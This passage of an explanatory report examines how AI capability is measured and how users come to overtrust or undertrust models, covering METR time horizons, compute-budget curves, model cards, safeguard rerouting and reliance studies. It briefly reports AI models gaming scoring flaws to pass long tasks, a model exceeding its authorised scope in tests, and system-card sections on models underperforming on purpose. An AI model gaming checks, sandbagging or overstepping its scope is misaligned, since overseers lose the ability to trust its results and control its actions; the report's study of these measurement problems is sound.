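One more success roughly doubles the estimate, and ten out of ten would give no finite estimate. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, which helps, but the estimate still depends heavily on the few long ones. Cotra, who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model was close to passing every task. Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR increased the number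 of long tasks from 14 to 31, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The same tasks are much better for measuring horizons at higher reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report that put the best public models' 50% horizon at about 12 hours (range 5 to 61) and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). Plenty of the tasks are around 1.5 hours long, so METR can see where success drops below 80%. A manager who needs work to succeed four times in five can use the 80% figure as a reference point, even though the test cannot measure how far the models' abilities extend. AISI's figure of 14 hours is also an 80% horizon, but it comes from hacking tasks, so the two are not comparable.

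Long tasks can also make a model's ceiling look higher than it is. According to Metavert, the same METR report found that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

Other tests have since shown that some models can do much longer tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. METR reports that AI agents completed tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. AISI notes that one model made progress with up to 1 billion tokens where earlier models could not. But MirrorCode tasks are unusually easy to check, because the original program determines what the copy should do.

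METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks, and its title ends with a warning that model capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Earlier that month, METR (2026) reported that it considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Such evidence can support a claim that one model is better than another, but it can't show where performance would level off as computing budgets grow.

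### A curve in place of a number

AISI and McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a curve of performance against computing budget. The reference point for a task *k* would then be *R(k, b)*, which varies with the budget *b*. A user who expected a model to score 50% could be overtrusting it at 1 million tokens and undertrusting it at 50 million, and the curve would show the budget at which overtrust becomes undertrust.

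A defender of fixed profiles can accept that performance changes with the computing budget. An engine's power changes with its speed, and engineers treat the curve relating the two as a property of the engine. Similarly, if every evaluator found the same curve relating a model's performance to its computing budget, the model would have a fixed profile, with a curve for each capability.

But evaluators wouldn't all find the same curve. On HealthBench, the curve for one long attempt was flat, while ten separate attempts with the same total budget did far better. Feedback changed the curve on Humanity's Last Exam. When OpenAI changed how the harness handled GPT-5.6 Sol's memory on ARC-AGI-3, the score rose while token use fell, so the old curve could not have predicted the result. McFadyen and colleagues tested only one scaffold, and they treat the submission rules and how the budget is divided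 as part of what an evaluation measures. In the formula *R = f(k, m, h, b, u)*, a curve shows the effect of the budget *b*, but the scaffold *h* and the user *u* still have to be fixed.

Reporting a curve therefore means accepting that a model has no single success rate on a task. The curve shows how the success rate depends on the computing budget, which is more useful than a list of separate scores because it also covers the budgets between the tested ones. Curves may also support rankings. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets and often started solving tasks with fewer tokens, so the curves mostly spread apart without crossing. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

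A performance curve is much less informative beyond the largest budget tested. AISI lists predicting the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones as an open problem. It is also working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing no longer lets a model complete new tasks. That would give evaluators a practical substitute for a ceiling, though a better scaffold could still move it.

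Most users need to know the success rate at the budget they will use, not where the curve ends, and cost can help them choose that budget. AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular, the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time when each attempt costs $2, 40% at $5 and 50% at $10. The cost per success is then $20, $12.50 and $20, respectively. A user who can verify the results gets the best value at $5 and should expect 40%, even though the curve is still rising. If the price of tokens later halves, $5 will buy what $10 buys now, and a user who still expects 40% at $5 will undertrust the same model by 10 percentage points.

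## What model cards claim and what users receive

Few users have the resources to measure a model's success rate at their own budget. Most rely on the short *model card* or much longer *system card* that the developer publishes with each release, and on academic studies.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), when a typical model did one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. Such a model could be accurate on average but inaccurate for some groups of people or some cameras. Their proposed card was a page or two long and stated the model's intended uses and its accuracy by group, instrument and environment. They thus wanted developers to report performance under stated conditions, which is close to the third view.

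System cards for the largest models now deal mainly with danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers misuse for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It also has sections on elicitation and a section on models that recognise a test or underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological, chemical and hacking capabilities, on AI that improves itself, and on how OpenAI uses the models internally.

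Cards for minor releases are much shorter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the card of the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in ten places, including for details of its architecture, training data and safety policies. Google didn't repeat its full set of danger tests. It had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged that the new model was not meaningfully more capable in the relevant areas, and concluded that it was unlikely to be dangerous either. Anthropic reasons similarly about Claude Opus 5, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already assessed. Comparing a model with its predecessor may be enough to judge whether it is dangerous, but a user can't work out a success rate from the comparison.

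Companies sometimes release a model before its card. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised, both to the US government and at an international summit, to publish such information.

### Three headline scores

The table shows one recent capability claim from each of the three developers. A dash means the developer doesn't give that condition in the sentence or table containing the score. The first row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the second from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the third from Google DeepMind's page on Gemini 4. Terminal-Bench-Science tests whether an agent can do scientific research tasks on a computer.

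| Claim | Score | Effort | Scaffold | Budget | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science | 74.6% | Highest available | — | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | — | — | — | — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon on Terminal-Bench-Science | 64.8% | — | — | — | — |

None of the three developers says that the score is a lower bound. Anthropic refers readers to its system card for the methods. OpenAI's figure matches the score ARC Prize reports for Astra in the provider adapter, but in the standard harness Astra scored at most 62.7%. Someone who read that Astra "saturates" the benchmark and then used it in software like the standard harness would overestimate its performance on these games by about 37 percentage points.

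Google DeepMind's more detailed notes on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model from May 2026, state that each score comes from single attempts with default sampling settings and no voting among answers. Google averages several runs on small benchmarks. Most of its scores for competing models come from those models' developers, and for the leading competitors it reports scores at the highest reasoning setting where possible.

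Google has not always counted attempts this way. In its notes on Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind (2026) counts a physics problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, but averages the results of eight runs in chemistry. If a model had a 20% chance of solving every physics and chemistry problem, Google would report 83% in physics and 20% in chemistry. Google DeepMind measured the coding score of an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a scaffold that made several attempts and let the model choose among them, whereas a programmer who sent one request would have received one attempt.

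Even two developers' figures for the same models on the same benchmark can differ. These are the scores on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1:

| Model | Anthropic's page | Google's page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 58.7% | 59.0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 43.3% |

Astra scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Anthropic's page but lower on Google's. Anthropic's own Fable 5.1 scores 9.3 points higher on Anthropic's page than on Google's. Google marks this row "(AA)", which probably means the scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that its combined index may not apply directly to every use. The two pages give identical scores on some other benchmarks, such as AutomationBench, presumably because both took them from one source.

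Outside testers sometimes get lower scores than developers do. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports scores 3 to 4 points below Google's on a science benchmark and asks whether Google used a different prompt, tools or several attempts.

Anthropic has published results over a range of budgets. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, describes graphs from the June 2026 release that plot scores against cost, including one for SWE-Bench Pro on which Mythos 5 leads at every price. These graphs are close to the performance curves that AISI recommends. For computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. With only one result for each model, the comparison doesn't show what either would gain from more time.

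The highest effort setting isn't always the best one to report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally stated that Fable 5 did best at maximum effort on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to high effort, a lower setting. A user who chose maximum effort because of the original card would probably have paid more for a worse result.

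### Two uses of a capability claim

A safety evaluator looks for the highest performance obtainable from a model, because a single set-up in which someone could use it to do serious harm is enough to cause concern. A user making an ordinary request needs to know how often the model succeeds in their own set-up.

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks with the best scaffold, maximum effort and ten attempts, but 20% in one attempt at the app's default settings. The developer has promised extra precautions for any model that can solve half the tasks. If the model card gives only the 20%, an evaluator will wrongly conclude that the model needs no extra precautions. If it gives only the 60%, a security engineer who uses the app will overestimate the model's success rate by 40 percentage points. Both numbers are accurate, and the card can report both.

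The two readers also differ in which mistakes they can tolerate. An evaluator can accept an estimate that is somewhat too high, since it may lead only to an unnecessary precaution. Users who overestimate a model leave errors unchecked, and those who underestimate it do work by hand that the model could have done. Developers also have a commercial reason to publish high scores, so the number users need is the one most likely to be missing from model cards.

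Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 combines scores from two models in a single column. Most entries are for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on. The entries for hacking and protein design are for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic makes available for such work only to approved users. For example, the Fable column contains a score of 76.3% on the hacking benchmark CyScenarioBench, labelled "Mythos 5.2". A reader who missed the label would expect that performance from Fable 5.2, which sends many hacking questions to a weaker model. In other fields the safeguards seem to lower scores only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, less than a percentage point above Fable 5.2.

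In the GPT-5.2 model card, OpenAI reports how often the model avoided producing forbidden content on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use, so a user who took them as typical would trust the model too little.

OpenAI later published the kind of estimate a user needs. Using prompts representative of real conversations with an earlier model, it estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs, before any filters outside the model. Developers could estimate capability in the same way, by grading answers to a sample of real requests at default settings. Grading would be harder, because checking tax advice takes more expertise than recognising an insult.

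A low failure rate also depends on the set-up. OpenAI's announcement of Astra reports that the model never exceeded its authorised scope in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a correction made six days after publication, adds that seeing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". A measured rate of harmful behaviour is therefore a lower bound on the worst rate across set-ups, just as a measured success rate is a lower bound on the best.

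### From the tested model to the product

Users can get a model with the same name as the one in the model card but not the set-up that produced its scores. The most common difference is the effort setting. Anthropic reports most scores for Fable 5.2 at the highest available effort, while developers let users choose lower settings to save time and money. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes adjustable effort as a way to control "the mix of quality, cost and latency".

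Usage limits have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the models' lower token use as a way to get more done within a subscription's limits. Someone with thirty tasks to do in a day and an allowance that covers ten at high effort must use a lower-effort setting for most of them or leave some undone. Their success rate for the day will be an average across settings, which a model card that reports only the top setting won't include.

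The product may also run a variant of the model that earned the score. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think achieved a gold-medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the publicly available model was different, and that Google had called it a "variation" of the one that earned that score. Epoch AI tested the public version through the Gemini app, where it could run code and search the web, so the evaluation measured the model together with its tools.

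Some products choose the model for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT switched automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the switching software had failed for part of the launch day and made GPT-5 seem far less capable than it was.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by design sent some requests, including ones about hacking and biology, to a weaker model as a safeguard. Anthropic states that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. It kept this arrangement in the next release, and its *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. With Fable 5.2, most Claude applications send flagged hacking questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Developers who connect their own software to the model have to set up this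 fallback themselves.

If the safeguards reroute a share *q* of someone's requests, the success rate they should expect is:

*R(user) = (1 − q) × R(strong model) + q × R(weaker model)*

Suppose the strong model succeeds on 80% of requests and the weaker one on 60%. A novelist whose requests never trigger the safeguards should expect 80% to succeed, while a security engineer who has half their requests rerouted to the weaker model should expect 70%. Running a benchmark with the safeguards on measures this effect only for the benchmark's own mix of requests, so the score could be accurate for the novelist but wrong for the engineer.

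If the product shows which model answered, the engineer can expect 80% of some answers and 60% of others instead of applying an average to all of them. Anthropic's original design for one safeguard did not allow this. The first version of the *System Card* for Fable 5, as quoted by a reader on Hacker News, described measures that made the model less effective at helping to build advanced language models and that would "not be visible to the user". Two days after the release, Anthropic changed the card to describe a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model instead.

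A hidden safeguard would have distorted what users learned from experience. An engineer who got poor help with a training program might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at programming. The engineer would then have correctly expected poor help with similar requests, but underestimated how well the model could help with a website.

Safeguards also catch harmless requests. Anthropic later revised Fable 5's biology safeguards and reported substantially fewer false alarms. A biology student might therefore have received more answers after the revision, even if the underlying model had not changed.

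### Updates and faults

Developers also change models without changing their names. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updated versions of both models, on 7 October, and its *Deployment safety* page lists another update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October. Readers of the cards can find these changes, but a user who sees only "Luna" in a menu may not know about them. A result for GPT-6 Luna, such as Lencevicius's finding that it failed when the scaffold discarded old turns, is therefore a result for one of at least three versions.

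An update can make a model worse at some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Google's May 2025 update of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on some tests than the March original. A June update reversed the losses and improved the model further. A user whose expectations were accurate in March would have overtrusted the model in May on the affected tasks.

Faults in the developer's computers can lower quality even when nobody has changed the model. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three overlapping faults had worsened Claude's answers since August. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer documents. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misdirected. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.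 Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

So the users who complained were right about their recent answers, even though Anthropic's benchmark scores were still accurate for a correctly running model. Users whose requests went to the wrong servers tended to stay on them, so two people with the same subscription could have had very different experiences in the same week.

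### Did GPT-4 lose capability in 2023?

In mid-2023, users complained that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had become worse. OpenAI denied making it less capable. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the model's March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy in identifying whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that worked without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many news reports treated these results as proof of decline.

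Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that couldn't tell primes from composites would therefore score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". By Harding and Sharadin's standard, such answers don't count as attempts, because they stay the same when the evaluator replaces a prime with a composite number.

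The June version put formatting marks around its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly. Chen and colleagues submitted the whole reply for testing, including the marks, and this made correct programs fail. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues revised their study to include composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June, about the same as guessing. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked. On the elicitation view, this leaves open whether GPT-4 had lost the ability, since another prompt might have made the June version reason. The evidence that only behaviour changed is therefore stronger for the programs, where removing the marks solves the problem, than for the primes.

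For many users the distinction made little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability. Suppose a company's software had sent GPT-4's replies straight to a program that ran them. In June the software would have stopped working, and the company should have lowered its expectation for that set-up to the new success rate. The distinction would have mattered when the company decided what to do next, because it could have stripped the formatting marks in an afternoon, whereas a real loss of programming ability would have been a reason to change models.

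### The *Frontier Lag* audit

Developers' model cards mostly encourage users to expect too much, because they report results from high settings. Academic studies can encourage users to expect too little by testing old or weak models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched for language-model papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 evaluated a model. For 12,668 of these, it could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

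The median paper tested models 10.45 index points behind the best available. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Part of the gap comes from the models' age, and part from researchers using a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.

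Papers often omit details that would help readers notice the gap. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave a date for their tests. Among papers on models that could reason before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

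They describe how such a claim might spread. Researchers test GPT-4o mini on clinical diagnosis without tools, web search or reasoning, and write in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis. A doctor who reads the article now expects less of every AI system, including one several generations newer that can search the medical literature. The researchers' measurement may be accurate, but the doctor is using it as the reference point for a different set-up.

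How much the doctor would undertrust the newer system depends on the task, but Epoch AI's formula gives a rough estimate. The table assumes a test whose difficulty is midway between the old and new models' capabilities, which makes the difference in their scores as large as possible.

| Index gap between the models | Difference on a test with WeirdML's slope | Difference on a test with ARC-AGI's slope |
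|---|---|---|
| 10.45 | 21 points | 50 points |
| 3.52 | 7 points | 18 points |

The smaller gap, 3.52, is only a third of the headline figure and is the median among the 746 papers that gave a test date and whose models had an index score. For most of the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date, and if their estimates were too late, the larger figure exaggerates the gap. Alternatively, researchers who report dates may take more care to test recent models. The evidence that academic papers lag behind is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap.

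Gringras and Salahshoor also suggest that several shortfalls could compound. If a paper's set-up retained 90% of the best performance in each of nine respects, such as tools, reasoning and scaffold, it would retain only about 39% overall (0.9<sup>9</sup>). This calculation is only illustrative, because it treats the nine effects as independent, although a better scaffold can make up for a weaker prompt. Several of the real comparisons behind their worked example also changed the model as well as the set-up.

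The audit measures distance from the best available model, which many people don't use. Someone with a free account might get a model close to the one in the paper, so reading the paper could leave them well calibrated. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a newer model, and the latest models may also fail at some of the tasks.

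Under a proposed 13-item checklist, authors would report details such as the model version and reasoning setting. Its proponents want journals and funders to enforce it. A doctor could then see that a study had tested GPT-4o mini without tools, but someone would still have to test the hospital's own system to learn how well it diagnoses patients.

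## How overtrust and undertrust are measured when performance varies

To find out whether the doctor expects too much or too little of the hospital's own system, researchers have to test the system and also measure what the doctor believes about it or how the doctor acts on its answers. The usual measures come from research on how people take advice, and each needs its own reference point.

### The common measures and their reference points

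| Measure | What researchers record | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Agreement with statements about the system | None, until researchers choose a performance figure |
| Predicted accuracy | How likely a person thinks an answer is to be right | Share of those answers that are right |
| Acceptance | How often a person accepts right and wrong outputs | Correctness of each output |
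| Switching | How often a person drops their own answer for the AI's | How often the AI is right when the two disagree |
| Weight of advice | How far a person moves a numerical estimate towards the AI's | The AI's accuracy relative to the person's |

Questionnaires depend the most on the researcher's judgment. The Trust in AI Scale, for example, has 30 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. An average rating of 4 could be too high for one system and too low for another. Researchers can tell whether it is too high or too low only by converting it to a percentage and choosing a figure to compare it with.

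Predicted accuracy is the most direct measure, because participants state their expectation as a probability. Researchers often summarise the results as an *expected calibration error*. They group answers by the confidence people expressed, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of 20 answers, of which 12 are right, and 50% confident in each of another 20, of which 14 are right. The gaps are 30 and 20 points, so the expected calibration error is 25 points. Average confidence (70%) is only 5 points above average accuracy (65%), because undertrust in the second group offsets most of the overtrust in the first.

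Another statistic, the *AUC*, is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and 100% for someone who always can. The AUC is close to what Lee and See call resolution. A person can have a high AUC and still be far too confident overall.

Acceptance rates measure users' behaviour rather than their beliefs. Suppose a user accepts 90% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the user accepts 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 14% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model gets only 50 right in a different set-up, a user who accepts answers at the same rates accepts 45 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 40% of the accepted answers are wrong. A researcher who reported only the 60% acceptance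 rate for wrong answers would miss this difference.

People who accept an AI's answer may have reached the same answer themselves. To allow for this, researchers can ask for a first answer before showing the AI's, then count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they calculate the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)*

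If a shopkeeper expects to sell 100 umbrellas, sees an AI's forecast of 160 and settles on 130, the weight is 0.5. The best weight depends on how accurate each forecaster is. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, it is:

*best weight = (person's error)² / ((person's error)² + (AI's error)²)*

When the shopkeeper is typically off by 20 umbrellas and the AI by 10, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 400/500, or 0.8. If the AI has no access to last year's sales and is typically off by 40, the best weight falls to 400/2,000, or 0.2. A weight of 0.5 is therefore underreliance in the first case and overreliance in the second.

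### Why the measures fit language models poorly

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that these measures suit programs that give one piece of advice with a definite right answer. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot over twenty messages may never have had a first answer of their own to switch from. The chatbot's early suggestions also influence the user's later questions, so it is hard to separate the user's ideas from the model's.

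Text is also harder to score than a yes-or-no prediction. A programmer may keep the structure of a program but rewrite half its functions. Someone choosing between two options may get arguments for both and no recommendation, or may agree with the model's argument and still reject its conclusion. Acceptance and switching don't fit these cases well, and weight of advice works only for numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how many words or suggestions a person adopts, and recording whether they click on sources or ask follow-up questions.

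People use language models for everything from looking up facts to seeking emotional support, so there is also no single standard of success. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether people achieve their goals. By their definition, people overrely if they rely on the model and don't get the outcome they wanted, and underrely if they don't rely on it and fail when relying on it was the only way to succeed.

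This works for conversations and essays, but it makes overreliance depend partly on luck, which was Fok and Weld's objection to judging reliance by single outcomes. The definition of underreliance also has to specify the model's set-up. Suppose a journalist gives up on a chatbot and misses a deadline. The chatbot would have found the missing facts if it had access to the newspaper's archive, but would have been no help without it. Whether the journalist underrelied depends on which set-up counts as relying on the model.

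Ibrahim and colleagues also consider the objection that there is little evidence of widespread overreliance. They reply that the evidence is scarce partly because researchers lack valid ways to measure overreliance. That is a fair reason to develop better measures, but until those exist, nobody can show that overreliance is common either.

### What people infer from a model's answers

People often decide what a model can do by trying it on a few questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise from those trials. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such responses across 79 kinds of task.

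For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Wrong answers affected their estimates more than right ones did. A program trained on the responses predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then used the program's predictions to estimate how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight models. When unwarranted confidence and unwarranted doubt counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. When the scoring represented a user who would rely on a model only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, though the best model scored only slightly higher, at 0.392. GPT-4's right answers tended to make people too confident about questions that it got wrong. The beliefs were predictions based on a single earlier answer, and the models are long out of date.

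The reasoning behind the result doesn't depend on those models, however. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects. If questions on the three subjects come up equally often, the first model correctly answers every question it is given and the second gets a third of its questions wrong, although it can answer everything the first can. The user's success rate therefore depends partly on which tasks they give the model.

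The survey covered generalisation from one question to another, but not from one set-up to another. Someone who watches Opus 4.6 fail at TR87 in a plain window has to generalise in both ways to predict how it will do on another game in another harness.

People can also judge an answer by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

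On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought that the models were more accurate than they were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, did much better:

| Model | AUC of participants' confidence | AUC of model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
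| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors, while phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were better calibrated and they told right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

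The size of the overtrust depends on which questions the researchers chose. They picked questions to cover the models' confidence levels roughly evenly, and on these GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 63%. A participant who expected GPT-3.5 to be right 70% of the time overtrusted it by 15 points, but the same expectation might have been accurate for easier questions. The effect of longer explanations depends less on the choice of questions, because people saw the same questions with long and short explanations.

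Participants' stated confidence in the models was too high, yet accepting even more of the models' answers would have slightly improved their results. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. With no better source of answers in the experiment, participants were right only 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

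Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured reliance by showing bilingual participants a difficult geography question and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose either to rely on the model or to look up the answer. They relied heavily on confident wording in every language tested, and were more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English.

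How much users should trust such wording depends on the model. In a separate test with exam questions, Rathi and colleagues found that about 15% of the answers GPT-4o expressed with strong certainty were wrong, compared with 49% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The figures also depend on the prompt, which contained examples of confident and hesitant answers. Even at 15%, relying on a confident answer isn't necessarily overreliance, because an occasional mistake about a capital city may matter less than the time it takes to look up each one.

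### What people infer from a description

Many users read about a model before they try it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants each used one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. They first saw a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they would use. For another third, it described a stronger model, so someone using GPT-3.5 might have read that it was GPT-5. The rest saw a description of a weaker model. All participants then worked with their model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

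Participants who had read about a stronger model initially rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work rose with the strength of the model participants actually used, and the description they had read had no significant effect on quality.

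The quality of people's work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither significant. Whether people felt the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50. However, the quality scores were noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated with those of human graders at only about 0.30, as did the human graders' scores with each other. This noise could hide a real link between results and opinions, though the scores were good enough to show that stronger models produced better work.

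The acronym task shows how hard it is to identify overreliance from behaviour. People who had read about a stronger model submitted text much closer to the model's own wording than people who had read about a weaker one (average similarity of 0.32 versus 0.17). They relied on the model more, as measured by how much of its text they adopted, but their work was no worse, so the outcome test doesn't clearly show that they overrelied.

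Morabito and colleagues' experiment shows that a description can raise or lower people's opinion of the same model, but not that either group overtrusted it, because participants were not asked to predict a success rate. An intelligence rating of 5.46 out of 7 doesn't correspond to one.

### A study in which the system was fixed

A system without prompts, scaffolds or budgets should be easier to study. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge one such system, a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. The researchers generated every prediction in advance. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases and rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, all from 0 to 100.

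Even here, the researchers used six performance indicators as reference points for people's judgements, including the program's overall accuracy and its accuracy, precision and recall on the cases that a participant saw. *Precision* is the share of melanoma warnings that are correct, and *recall* is the share of melanomas that the program detects. Suppose 5 of the 15 lesions are melanomas, and the program detects 3 of them and raises one false alarm. The table shows the error of someone whose trust is 70 out of 100.

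| Reference point | Performance | Error when trust is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (12 of 15 cases) | 80% | −10 points |
| Precision (3 of 4 warnings) | 75% | −5 points |
| Recall (3 of 5 melanomas) | 60% | +10 points |

In the study, average trust while judging the cases was 70, which statistically matched only the accuracy participants experienced. Scores on the trust questionnaire mostly matched recall. Ventura and colleagues warn that these matches may be due to chance. Participants gave nearly the same answers about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, so they may not have seen these as separate questions.

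The study also shows how someone's calibration score can improve or worsen without any change in their trust, because the performance it is measured against has changed. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in people's trust, but an average of 31% of the variation in the distance between their trust and the six indicators. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in the program's performance. But accuracy, precision and recall differed between the sets, so the distances would have differed even if everyone had reported the same trust.

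Researchers can solve the problem of several indicators by asking a precise question that has one answer for a given program, such as how many of its next 15 predictions will be right. For a language model, the answer still differs between set-ups.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

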